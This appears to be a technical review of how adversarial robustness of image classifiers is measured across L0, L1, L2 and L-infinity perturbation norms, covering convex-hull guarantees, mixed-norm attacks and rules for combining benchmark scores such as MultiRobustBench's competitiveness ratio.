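A perturbation can be small in total and still ruin a picture if the attacker can choose how to distribute it. Kotyan and Vargas therefore want to limit how the change is spread. In their view, L0 does this by limiting how many pixels change, and L-infinity by limiting how much any one pixel can change. You can't tell from an L1 total how many pixels changed or by how much each, and they extend this objection to L2.

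The argument overstates the difference. None of the four norms depends on where the changes are, so the same ten pixel changes have the same size whether they are scattered over the background or lined up across the object. L0 limits only the number of changes and L-infinity only their strength, while L2 limits both, though more loosely. At the customary CIFAR-10 L2 threshold of 0.5, or 127.5 levels, no colour value can change by more than 127.5 levels, and at most 162 of the 3,072 values can change by ten levels or more.

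The paper also offers a counterexample, a picture made unrecognisable by a change with an L2 size of 356 levels. It compares this with 765, its mistaken figure for the largest L2 size of a one-pixel change, but 356 is also below the correct maximum of about 442.

However, 356 is about 2.8 times the customary L2 threshold of 127.5. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an attacker with an L2 budget of 356 can replace the whole image with one flat colour if the root-mean-square difference between the image and that colour is at most 6.4 levels. With a budget of 127.5, the limit is 2.3 levels, which only the faintest pictures meet. The example is a good reason to reject an L2 threshold as high as 356, but a test at the customary threshold would not allow the change it describes.

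Very faint pictures aren't safe under the paper's preferred norms either. With a threshold of ten levels, the Threshold Attack can turn a picture into a single flat colour if all its values lie within ten levels of that colour. At this threshold, the attack's perturbations can reach an L2 size of 554, well above that of the counterexample.

Kotyan and Vargas add that L1 and L2 sizes vary enormously with the size of the picture, and that methods are hard to compare because they often use different amounts of perturbation. The first problem also affects L0, since ten pixels are a much smaller share of a large picture than of a small one. The second disappears when the tester fixes a threshold, as the combined test does for L0 and L-infinity.

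### Perturbations that neither attack can try

Kotyan and Vargas describe L1 and L2 attacks as mixtures of two strategies, changing a few pixels strongly and changing all pixels slightly. Some very small mixtures are outside both the L0 and L-infinity limits, so testing only the two pure strategies can miss them, even though this description suggests that those tests might be enough.

Suppose an attacker changes one colour value by 11 levels and one colour value in each of ten other pixels by 1 level. At threshold 10, the Few-Pixel Attack can't make this change because it alters eleven pixels, and the Threshold Attack can't because one value moves by more than ten levels. Yet the change has an L2 size of √(11² + 10) ≈ 11.4 levels, or 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than a tenth of the usual L2 threshold.

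This is the smallest such change, measured by L2. Without the L0 half of the test, the smallest change outside the limits would be 11 levels in a single value, which has an L2 size of 11. Adding the L0 half extends the guaranteed L2 radius by less than half a level. If colour values could vary continuously, the L0 half would add nothing, because the attacker could break the pixel limit by changing ten more pixels by an arbitrarily small amount.

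A classifier that resisted every allowed perturbation would probably resist this one too, because ten changes of one level hardly matter. The example shows only that the guarantee doesn't follow from the two limits. Whether it holds in practice depends on how the classifier responds to perturbations between those limits.

### When two norms do cover a third

Croce and Hein worked out the corresponding guarantee for L1 and L-infinity. Let ε₁ and ε∞ be the two thresholds and n the number of colour values. If a classifier resists every perturbation within either threshold, the L2 radius that this guarantees is

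√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (n − 1))

The smallest perturbation, measured in L2, that reaches both the L1 and L-infinity limits has one value at the L-infinity limit and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the others. With the usual CIFAR-10 thresholds of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, this gives a guaranteed L2 radius of about 0.22. The L1 limit alone would guarantee almost exactly the same radius.

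A linear classifier gives a much stronger guarantee. It separates two classes with a flat boundary, so all the pictures on one side form a half-space. If two altered pictures are on the correct side, every weighted average of them is too. Robustness to both sets of perturbations therefore extends to their convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of perturbations from the two sets. According to the theorem of Croce and Hein, the largest L2 radius inside the hull is

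ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For thresholds of 12 and 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, which gives 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.61. The result is always close to √(ε₁ × ε∞), and equals it when the ratio is a whole number. Unlike the radius for the two sets alone, it doesn't shrink as pictures get larger.

The table shows both formulas applied to three sets of thresholds from earlier sections. ImageNet pictures are 224 by 224 pixels here, and all sizes are on the 0-to-1 scale.

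| Data set | L1 and L-infinity thresholds | L2 radius from the two sets | L2 radius from the hull | L2 threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 12 and 8/255 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 40 and 4/255 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, RAMP | 255 and 4/255 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier that passed the usual L1 and L-infinity tests would also pass the usual L2 test. On ImageNet, whether it would depends on the L1 threshold. With AutoAttack's reference values, the L2 threshold is almost four times the L2 radius guaranteed by passing the other two tests, so even a linear classifier would need a separate L2 test.

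Many neural networks are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the space of pictures into regions and behaves as a linear classifier inside each one. The theorem applies around each picture, within that picture's region. For each picture, Croce and Hein replace the thresholds in the formula with the L1 and L-infinity distances to the nearest boundary, either of the region or between classes.

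The guarantee is useful only if the regions are large, so they penalize the network during training whenever a boundary is closer to a training image than a chosen L1 or L-infinity distance. The penalty doesn't include L2 distance, but they report that the resulting networks were the first with non-trivial proven robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together.

The results for ordinary adversarial training are consistent with the theorem, though they don't prove that the networks are close to linear. E-AT never trains on L2 attacks, but at an L2 threshold of 0.5 it was almost as robust to them as SAT, which does train on them. E-AT fell far behind RAMP when Jiang and Singh raised the threshold to 1.5, well beyond the radius of 0.61.

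### Can L0 replace L1?

The theorem pairs L-infinity with L1, but the combined test uses L0, which can take the place of L1 for a linear classifier. Changing a value shifts the classifier's score by the size of the change times a fixed weight. If every value can move by up to 1, an attacker who may change k values does best by moving the k most heavily weighted ones by 1 each. An L1 attacker whose changes may total up to k can do no better, because no value can move further than 1. A classifier that resists all changes to k values therefore also resists every L1 perturbation of size up to k. Resisting changes to k pixels is at least as hard, since each pixel has three values.

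The same reasoning as for the hull then gives an L2 radius for the combined test. At robustness level th, the limits correspond to an L1 size of th and an L-infinity size of th/255, so the radius is

√(th × th/255) = th/√255

This is 0.06 at level 1, 0.19 at level 3, 0.31 at level 5 and 0.63 at level 10. A linear classifier that was safe at level 10 under both norms would therefore resist L2 perturbations up to 0.63, above the customary 0.5, and L1 perturbations up to 10, just below the customary 12. This is a better defence of the authors' choice than the one they give.

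The guarantee assumes that every value can move across the full range, which no real picture allows in both directions. In a mid-grey picture, each value can move by only about 0.5, so changing ten pixels covers an L1 size of only 5, and the guaranteed L2 radius falls to about 0.44. If the harmful direction is towards white and the picture is already nearly white, changing a few pixels has very little effect, but an L1 attacker can still add up small changes across many pixels.

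The link also fails when the boundary is curved. Averaging many sparse perturbations produces a dense one with small changes. A linear classifier's score for the average is the average of its scores for the sparse perturbations, so the average can't cause an error unless at least one of them does. A curved boundary can bend inwards between the sparse perturbations and come much closer to the original picture, so the average can cause an error even when none of them does.

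For example, suppose a classifier mislabels a picture only when at least 11 pixels have each changed by at least 11 levels. It passes both the L0 and L-infinity tests at all four thresholds. Yet changing one colour value by 11 levels in each of 11 pixels causes an error. This change has an L2 size of only 11 × √11 ≈ 36.5 levels, or 0.14, and an L1 size of 121 levels, or 0.47, far below the customary limit of 12.

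Some real networks are clearly far from linear. The defence C16, trained on L0 attacks, failed almost completely at the L1 threshold of 12. A linear network would pass that test if it resisted changes to 12 colour values, or 24 for a mid-grey picture, and C16 was trained on attacks that could change far more. L0 robustness alone is therefore a poor substitute for an L1 test.

The combined test would still have exposed C16, because C16 also fails under L-infinity. Defences trained on L-infinity, many of which do badly under L1, also had the lowest average scores under L0. A network that did well under both L0 and L-infinity but failed under L1 or L2 would be much stronger evidence against the combined test. The eleven-pixel classifier behaves this way, but it is artificial.

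For a model with usable gradients, a tester has little reason to skip L1 and L2 tests, because AutoAttack already covers both norms. Testing only L0 and L-infinity is easier to justify in black-box tests, where each additional search requires many thousands of queries.

### Attacks that mix sparse and dense changes

An attack can combine norms by limiting both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change, as the earlier attack *SparseFool* does. At the same thresholds as the combined test, such an attack can't find anything new, because the L0 and L-infinity tests both already allow every perturbation it makes. It becomes informative when it changes more pixels than the L0 test allows.

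*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* does this with a limit that adapts to the picture. For each colour value, it measures the variation among the pixel and its two immediate neighbours, once along the row and once along the column. It takes the smaller of the two standard deviations, and its square root, σ, determines how far the value may move:

new value = (1 + λσ) × old value, with λ between −κ and κ

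The three colour channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the attack mostly changes brightness and leaves the hue roughly intact. In a flat patch of sky, or along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, σ is zero and the pixel can't change. A change along such an edge would be easy to spot.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used κ = 0.4 and allowed 100 changed pixels. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.04, σ is 0.2, and a value of 200 can move by up to 16 levels. Such perturbations can exceed both limits of the combined test. The table compares them with an attack that can change ten pixels to any colour. For each case, it shows the percentage robust accuracy on 500 pictures under the stronger of the paper's own two attacks.

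| Trained against | Ten pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, limited by σ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 | 27.6 |
| L-infinity | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| L2 | 13.8 | 53.2 |
| L0 | 46.0 | 34.6 |
| Changes limited by σ | 5.6 | 62.8 |

L0 training helps most against attacks that change ten pixels strongly. Against attacks that change 100 pixels subtly, it adds only seven points, while L-infinity and L2 training add more than 20. A sparse but faint attack can therefore behave more like a dense one, so the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to which defence will work. The models trained on σ-limited changes did best against the subtle attacks but had almost no resistance to attacks that could change ten pixels to any colour.

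The extra pixels can also make an attack harder to see. In the paper's large example picture, changing 0.04% of the 50,176 pixels (about 20) leaves obvious dots, while changing 2.7% (about 1,350) under the σ limit is hard to notice. The example pictures show what the method can do, but not how often people would miss the changes.

Tramèr and Boneh tried a different mixture, in which the attacker splits a single allowance between two norms. For example, an attacker who uses 30% of the L1 threshold can use up to 70% of the L-infinity threshold. Every such perturbation lies in the convex hull, so for a linear classifier the mixture is no stronger than the better of the two single-norm attacks.

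They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained against both norms, with thresholds of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. Robust accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could choose either norm for each image and 58.0% when it could also mix them. They conclude that the network behaves much like a locally linear one. The drop is small, and some of it may come from the extra search, since a longer attack can find more errors even without mixing.

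They also proved that mixing can matter a great deal for a non-linear classifier. An example uses the toy data from the previous section, with one strong value and 2,500 weak values centred on 0.04 times the label. The strong value now matches the label 97.7% of the time, and the thresholds are 0.06 for L-infinity and 3 for L1.

One classifier adds the weak values to a fixed bonus that depends only on the sign of the strong value. An L1 attacker can reverse the bonus but gains nothing by pushing the strong value further. The weak values often outweigh the reversed bonus, and the classifier is right at least 65% of the time when the attacker must choose one norm.

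A mixed attacker uses a third of the L1 threshold to move the strong value to 0. It also uses two-thirds of the L-infinity threshold to shift every weak value by 0.04, which centres them all on 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. A classifier that passes both pure tests is therefore not protected from an attacker who uses only part of each threshold.

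*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) gave the attacker more freedom. At each step, the attack calculates the best L1, L2 and L-infinity moves, chooses among them separately for each colour value, and applies each norm's threshold only to the values assigned to that norm. The table compares its results with those of AutoAttack under whichever single norm lowered robust accuracy most. The figures are percentages, and the three-norm models were trained with MSD.

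| Model | Best single norm | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on three norms | 44.1 (L-infinity) | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-100, trained on three norms | 22.2 (L-infinity) | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, three L-infinity defences | 10.7, 8.6, 7.1 (L1) | 20.7, 21.3, 20.7 |
| ImageNet, three defences | 55.4, 47.0, 37.9 (L-infinity) | 53.5, 39.4, 31.7 |

The drop from 44.1% to 26.0% is much larger than the three points that Tramèr and Boneh found, but the attacker also had a larger budget. It could use the full L1 threshold on some values and the full L-infinity threshold on the rest, instead of dividing one budget between them. With three norms, the total change can be up to three times what the convex hull allows. Even a linear classifier that passed all three tests could fail against the combined attack, because the effects of the changes add up. Differences between the networks and thresholds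 may also explain part of the gap.

The fair comparison for the first row would be union accuracy, which can't be higher than 44.1%. In the earlier six-method comparison, MSD's union accuracy was one point below its L-infinity accuracy, so the correction would probably be small.

The mixed attack did worse than plain L1 on the three L-infinity defences for CIFAR-10. It could have made the same perturbations by assigning every value to L1, so its search must have missed many errors. The true robust accuracy of these models against mixed perturbations is therefore at most 7.1% to 10.7%. The 26.0% for the three-norm model may also be too high.

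On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues found that the mixed perturbations distorted the three-norm model's images slightly less than AutoAttack's L-infinity perturbations did, as measured by LPIPS (0.0074 against 0.0079) and SSIM (0.961 against 0.954). The mixed attack stops as soon as it succeeds, which helps limit the distortion. Software rather than people judged the images, but the scores suggest that a mixture can exceed every single-norm limit without looking more damaged. A tester who also ran L1 and L2 attacks would still miss such mixtures.

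### Changes outside every norm

Small norm limits also exclude rotations, shifts and warps. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker shift CIFAR-10 pictures by up to three pixels and rotate them by up to 30 degrees. A network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against those attacks at 4/255, but only about 9% against shifts and rotations, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. Training against both kinds of change raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind, but only to 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. The convex-hull argument does not apply here, because rotating a picture rearranges its values, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that such mixtures can be stronger than either kind alone, even against a linear classifier. Kotyan and Vargas also mention stickers and specially patterned glasses, which usually cover far more than ten pixels. Norm-based attacks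 also miss the invariance-based failures described earlier.

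## How should scores under several norms be combined?

Testing under several norms gives each model several scores, but whoever deploys a model has to choose one. If one model scores better under every norm, most ways of combining the scores rank it first. Otherwise the top model varies with the combining rule, and most rules depend on an assumption about how the attacker behaves.

### Five rules and the attackers they assume

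For norm p and image i, let cₚ(i) be 1 if the model still labels the image correctly under attack, and 0 if it doesn't. Three rules combine these values in different ways:

- weighted average: Σ wₚ × (average over i of cₚ(i)), with weights wₚ that add up to 1
- worst norm: minimum over p of (average over i of cₚ(i))
- union accuracy: average over i of (minimum over p of cₚ(i))

A weighted average is appropriate when the attacker's choice of norm doesn't depend on the model and the evaluator knows how often each kind of attack occurs. The worst-norm score suits an attacker who knows which norm lowers the model's accuracy most and uses it on every image. Union accuracy suits an attacker who can pick a different norm for each image, for example by trying them all. Each of these attackers has more freedom than the one before, so union accuracy is never higher than the worst-norm score, which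 is never higher than the weighted average.

Jiang and Singh use two of these rules for different threats. They average accuracy over five severity levels for ordinary image corruption, which is not adversarial, and their RAMP network scores 75.5%. They use union accuracy for attacks that were absent from the network's training, and it scores 26.1%.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In the comparison of six training methods described earlier, RAMP has the highest union accuracy (44.6%) but the lowest average over L1, L2 and L-infinity (53.4%). E-AT has the highest average (54.6%) but a union accuracy of 42.4%.

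Separate reporting requires no assumption about the attacker and leaves the decision to the reader. It can still produce a verdict if the evaluator sets a minimum score for each norm. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes testing against several attacks as a game between a defender and an attacker. One version applies this kind of rule, and the defender wins only if the model's error under each attack stays within that attack's limit. Other versions use the expected error or the error under the worst attack.

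A model's win count doesn't measure its robustness to any particular attacker, and it depends on which other models are compared. In Kotyan and Vargas's tally, which uses a five-point margin, CapsNet and AllConv had five wins each, ResNet two and WideResNet one. If the adversarially trained ResNet had been eligible, it would have won all four L-infinity columns by more than five points. CapsNet and AllConv would have dropped to two wins each, and the plain ResNet would have tied with WideResNet, although neither model had changed.

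### Weighting the combined test

The results at thresholds 5 and 10 show how much the weights matter. Averaging each model's success rates over the two thresholds gives one figure per norm. If L-infinity has a share w of the weight, the combined rate is

(1 − w) × L0 rate + w × L-infinity rate

The table gives the four best undefended architectures, in per cent. The last column multiplies clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail.

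| Model | L0 success | L-infinity success | Success, equal weights | Robust accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 53.0 | 84.5 | 68.8 | 24.7 |
| AllConv | 67.0 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 26.1 |
| DenseNet | 72.0 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| ResNet | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 19.2 |

By success rate, CapsNet is the most robust architecture when L-infinity has less than about 57% of the weight, AllConv is the most robust from there to about 83%, and DenseNet is the most robust above that. CapsNet and AllConv tie when 53 + 31.5w = 67 + 7w, where w is the weight on L-infinity, which gives w ≈ 57%. AllConv and DenseNet tie when 67 + 7w = 72 + w, which gives w ≈ 83%. ResNet is not the most robust at any weight, because AllConv beats it under both norms. The same is true of the three architectures missing from the table.

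Scoring by robust accuracy lowers both crossing points, so CapsNet leads only up to a weight of about 43%, and AllConv leads from there to about 52%. At equal weights, AllConv leads DenseNet by 0.1 points and CapsNet by 1.4, whereas CapsNet led when scored by success rate. CapsNet does worse on robust accuracy because it mislabels more clean images than the other two.

Under the worst-norm rule, DenseNet ranks as the most robust by either measure, since its higher success rate is 73%, compared with 74% for AllConv and 84.5% for CapsNet. If wins are counted instead, CapsNet ranks first, with wins in three of the same four columns. An evaluator could therefore name any of three architectures as the most robust from the same results.

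None of these leads is reliable on 100 images. A single success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Averaging four rates would reduce that to 2.3 points if the tests were independent, but they overlap, because any perturbation allowed at threshold 5 is also allowed at threshold 10. CapsNet's 1.8-point lead over AllConv at equal weights is smaller than either figure.

The crossing points also depend on the choice of thresholds and optimiser. At threshold 5 alone, CapsNet has the lowest success rate, or ties for it, at every weight. At threshold 10 alone, it has the lowest rate only when L-infinity has less than about 48% of the weight. Using CapsNet's CMA-ES rates from the preliminary trial for L0 would raise the first crossing point from 57% to 72%. Because the calibration of the two norms is also unsettled, a precise weight gives a false impression of accuracy.

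Including the defended models changes the answer again. By success rate, the model with total variance minimisation ranks first at every weight, largely because it had already mislabelled the easy targets. Without that model, the adversarially trained ResNet ranks above CapsNet at every L-infinity weight above about 35%.

### When the attacker can choose for each image

An evaluator can't work out union accuracy from the separate scores for each norm. Suppose an L0 attack breaks half of a model's images and an L-infinity attack also breaks half. If both break the same images, the model keeps 50% accuracy against an attacker who can use either. If they break different images, its accuracy falls to 0%. The average score and the worst score are 50% in both cases.

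At threshold 10, the Few-Pixel Attack broke 85% of the images for ResNet and the Threshold Attack 83%. From these figures alone, an attacker with both could break anything from 85% to 100%. Kotyan and Vargas also report that about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of the attacks, which is enough to find the total. Adding 85 and 83 counts the images that both attacks broke twice and the others once. Adding the 17 makes every broken image count twice, so the share broken by at least one attack is

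(85 + 83 + 17) / 2 = 92.5%

If an image counts as robust only when it withstands both the L0 and L-infinity attacks, ResNet fails on 92 or 93 of 100 images. Its robust accuracy is then about 7%, compared with 14% under L0 alone and 16% under L-infinity alone.

CapsNet does worse by this measure because the Threshold Attack alone broke 97% of its images. But the attacks' average success rate over the two norms at threshold 10 is lower on CapsNet (77%) than on ResNet (84%). CapsNet would therefore be the better choice against an attacker who picks a norm at random, while ResNet would be better against one who can try both. The real difference under the union is probably smaller, because the Threshold Attack seems to have missed many adversarial examples on ResNet.

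The published rates don't show whether AllConv or DenseNet is more robust under the union. The two attacks together could break between 77% and 100% of the images for AllConv, and between 78% and 100% for DenseNet. A model that does better under each norm separately can still do worse under the union if fewer of its images are broken by both attacks.

Adding an attack to the list can lower union accuracy but never raise it. Two union accuracies are comparable only if they come from the same attacks at the same thresholds. A longer list gives the tester more attempts at every image, so part of any drop may come from the extra attempts.

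### Twenty defences and three winners

The 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues covers more models and uses stronger attacks. It ranks the defences by their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) under each norm separately and doesn't average the index across norms. The combined scores below are calculated from the benchmark's results for the largest ensembles, only to compare the rules.

| Defence | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Mean of L0 and L-infinity | Mean of all four | Lowest of four |
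|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 61.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 |
| C8 | L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 43.3 |
| C11 | L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 45.6 |
| C16 | L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 42.9 | 30.7 | 13.5 |

Among all 20 CIFAR-10 defences, C6 has the highest mean score over L0 and L-infinity, C8 the highest mean over all four norms, and C11 the highest minimum. C6 is only slightly ahead of C4, another L-infinity model, which has a mean of 60.6. C8 and C11 lead the next-best defences on those measures by 2.9 and 4.5 points, respectively.

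Adding L1 and L2 to the mean moves C8 from 11th place to first and C6 from first to ninth. Choosing which norms to include also determines how much each one counts, even in an equally weighted mean. With four norms instead of two, L-infinity has half its previous weight, and half the total weight goes to L1 and L2, under which C8 does very well.

The top rank also depends on the weights when only L0 and L-infinity are combined. C16 ranks first when L-infinity has less than about 19% of the weight, C9 between about 19% and 40%, and C6 above that. Counting first places doesn't settle the ranking, because C16, C8, C11 and C6 each rank first under one norm. C16 would therefore tie for the top place even though it keeps very little robustness outside L0.

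The worst-norm rule is less sensitive to the choice of norms in this pool. C11, C9, C8, C2 and C13 are the top five, in that order, whether the minimum covers all four norms or only L0 and L-infinity. Each of the five has its lowest DOI under one of those two norms.

Another weakness of averaging DOI is that adding a stronger model to the pool can change the other models' order in the mean. If the new model is stronger under one norm, it lowers the other models' scores under that norm without changing their order there. For example, if a new model raised the best obtainable L-infinity area by half, L0 would have more influence on the mean of L0 and L-infinity, and C9 would overtake C6 even though neither model had changed.

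### MultiRobustBench and its reference networks

Dai and colleagues designed MultiRobustBench to test models against a much wider range of attacks. They ran nine attack types at 20 strengths each on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The nine types are:

- L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks
- ReColor, which shifts the colours of the picture
- StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances
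- elastic attacks, which warp the picture smoothly
- L1 and L-infinity attacks on the picture's JPEG encoding, the compressed form in which many image files store it
- attacks limited by LPIPS, the distortion measure described earlier

The strengths rise in equal steps, up to 30 for L1, 2.5 for L2 and 0.1 (about 25 pixel levels) for L-infinity. To save computation, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for these norms. For each image, they used binary search to find the weakest strength that caused a misclassification, then calculated accuracy at all 20 strengths from the results.

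Their main measure is the competitiveness ratio (CR), which compares a model with one trained specifically for the attack:

CR(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

Here acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) is the best accuracy any model could achieve under P. Because acc*(P) is unknown, Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three ResNet-18 networks on the attack and averaging their results. A larger or better-trained model can therefore score above 100. One leaderboard ranks models by their average CR over all attacks and strengths, counting unattacked images as one more case, and the other ranks them by their lowest CR.

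Unlike the ratio, Kang and colleagues' calibrated score adds up accuracies over several attack strengths before dividing. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under a weak attack and 5% under a strong one, and the reference networks keep 80% and 20%. The individual ratios are 75 and 25, so the average CR is 50. Dividing the summed accuracies, 65 by 100, gives a higher score of 65 because the weak attack contributes more to both totals. In the benchmark, dividing the sums gave higher scores but the same three leading models.

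Dai and colleagues prefer CR to union accuracy because a single very hard attack can make union accuracy uninformative. If the best available model does no better than chance under that attack, every model's union accuracy will be low, however accurate it is under the other attacks. This is a good reason to use CR to measure the progress of defences, but a weaker reason to use it when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. A real attacker may well use the very hard attack, and a model with a CR of 100 can still fail on most images.

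### What the benchmark found

A network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity with additional data had the highest average CR, at 67.76. A network trained only on L2, with a million synthetic images added, came second at 65.44. It beat the remaining networks trained on all three norms, so training on more norms didn't guarantee a better average.

The highest worst-case CR was only 3.30. Since acc* can't exceed 100%, the model with that score kept at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A program that labelled every picture "cat" would be right on 10% of a balanced test set under every attack, so its worst-case CR would be at least 10 and it would rank first. The worst-case ranking therefore shows how much current defences need to improve, but it is a poor guide to which model to use.

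The maximum strengths contribute to these low scores. The L-infinity range ends at about the size that reliably misled people on CIFAR-10 in the earlier work described above. Measuring accuracy against reference networks only partly corrects for this, because a model can still score close to zero at a strength where the true label is in doubt.

Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Averaged over strengths, the best CR was 38.48 under elastic attacks and 50.35 under StAdv. None of the three models with the highest overall averages achieved either result. Longer training on LPIPS attacks raised the average CR but lowered the worst-case CR because of elastic attacks, so reporting only the average would have hidden the decline.

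More training data also raised the average without clearly improving the worst case for LPIPS-trained networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher CR than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although earlier studies had found that larger networks resist single-norm attacks better. These training experiments used weaker norm attacks than the leaderboard, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

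### The stability constant

The benchmark's other measure concerns sudden drops in accuracy. If a model was trained on L2 perturbations up to 0.50, its accuracy shouldn't collapse at 0.51. The stability constant (SC) is the largest value of

|acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is an attack within the model's training limits and P₂ is any attack of similar strength. The strength s(P) is the error of a reference network trained on P, and the two strengths may differ by at most three percentage points. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% between two attacks whose strengths differ by two points, the ratio is 10. A lower constant means a more stable model.

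The published constants are much larger than that, reaching 5,823. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 5,823 requires two attacks whose strengths differ by less than 0.02 points. Retraining the reference networks could easily change such a small difference. The largest constants may therefore depend more on which attacks have almost equal reference errors than on how smoothly a model's robustness declines.

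A very low constant can be misleading too. One model scored 1.75, but its training included no adversarial examples, so only unattacked images could serve as P₁. When Dai and colleagues narrowed the permitted difference in strength to one point, the model's constant fell to zero because so few comparisons remained. The MultiRobustBench website therefore advises using SC mainly to compare defences trained under the same threat model.

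### Attacks that have no weight

The average CR gives every attack type the same weight, so the list of attacks determines how much each kind of threat counts. Three of the nine types are ordinary norm attacks, and two others apply norms to the JPEG encoding. StAdv and elastic attacks both move pixels, so pixel movement gets two-ninths of the weight.

The list includes no L0 attacks, so C16, the L0 defence from the 2026 benchmark, would get no credit for its main strength, and a model that failed after a change to one pixel would not directly lose any score. The list also has no patch attacks, which replace one region of the picture as a sticker would. Dai and colleagues mention patch attacks as a threat that a defender might fail to anticipate, but don't test them.

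In December 2025 the MultiRobustBench website still listed the same nine attack types. It also shows results for snow, fog, global colour changes and simple geometric distortions, but these don't count towards the rankings. Most of the attacks that do count need gradients, so the benchmark excludes models that don't provide usable ones.

### What readers need to reweight a result

The report should let readers who expect a different attacker recalculate the result. For a weighted average or a worst-norm score, they need only each model's robust accuracy at every norm and threshold, or the attack's success rate against it and its clean accuracy on the same images. The report must give the units of each threshold and say whether L0 counts pixels or colour values. It should also give the attack, its settings, its computing budget and the number of images, so that readers can judge whether a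 small lead is meaningful.

Computing union accuracy requires attacking the same images under every norm and recording the results for each image. The combined test could provide this record with little extra work by listing the lowest level at which each attack succeeded on each image, or noting that it never did. With 100 images and two norms, that is 200 entries per model. Reporting the smallest perturbation found for each image would be more useful, because readers could then choose their own thresholds. Images that the model mislabels without an attack should be listed with a distance of zero.

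Scores that compare a model with others also need their denominators, which are the accuracies of the reference networks for CR and the best areas obtainable from the pool for DOI. Users of the MultiRobustBench website can already choose which of the nine attack types to include in the measures, but they can't give any weight to L0 because the benchmark has no L0 results.
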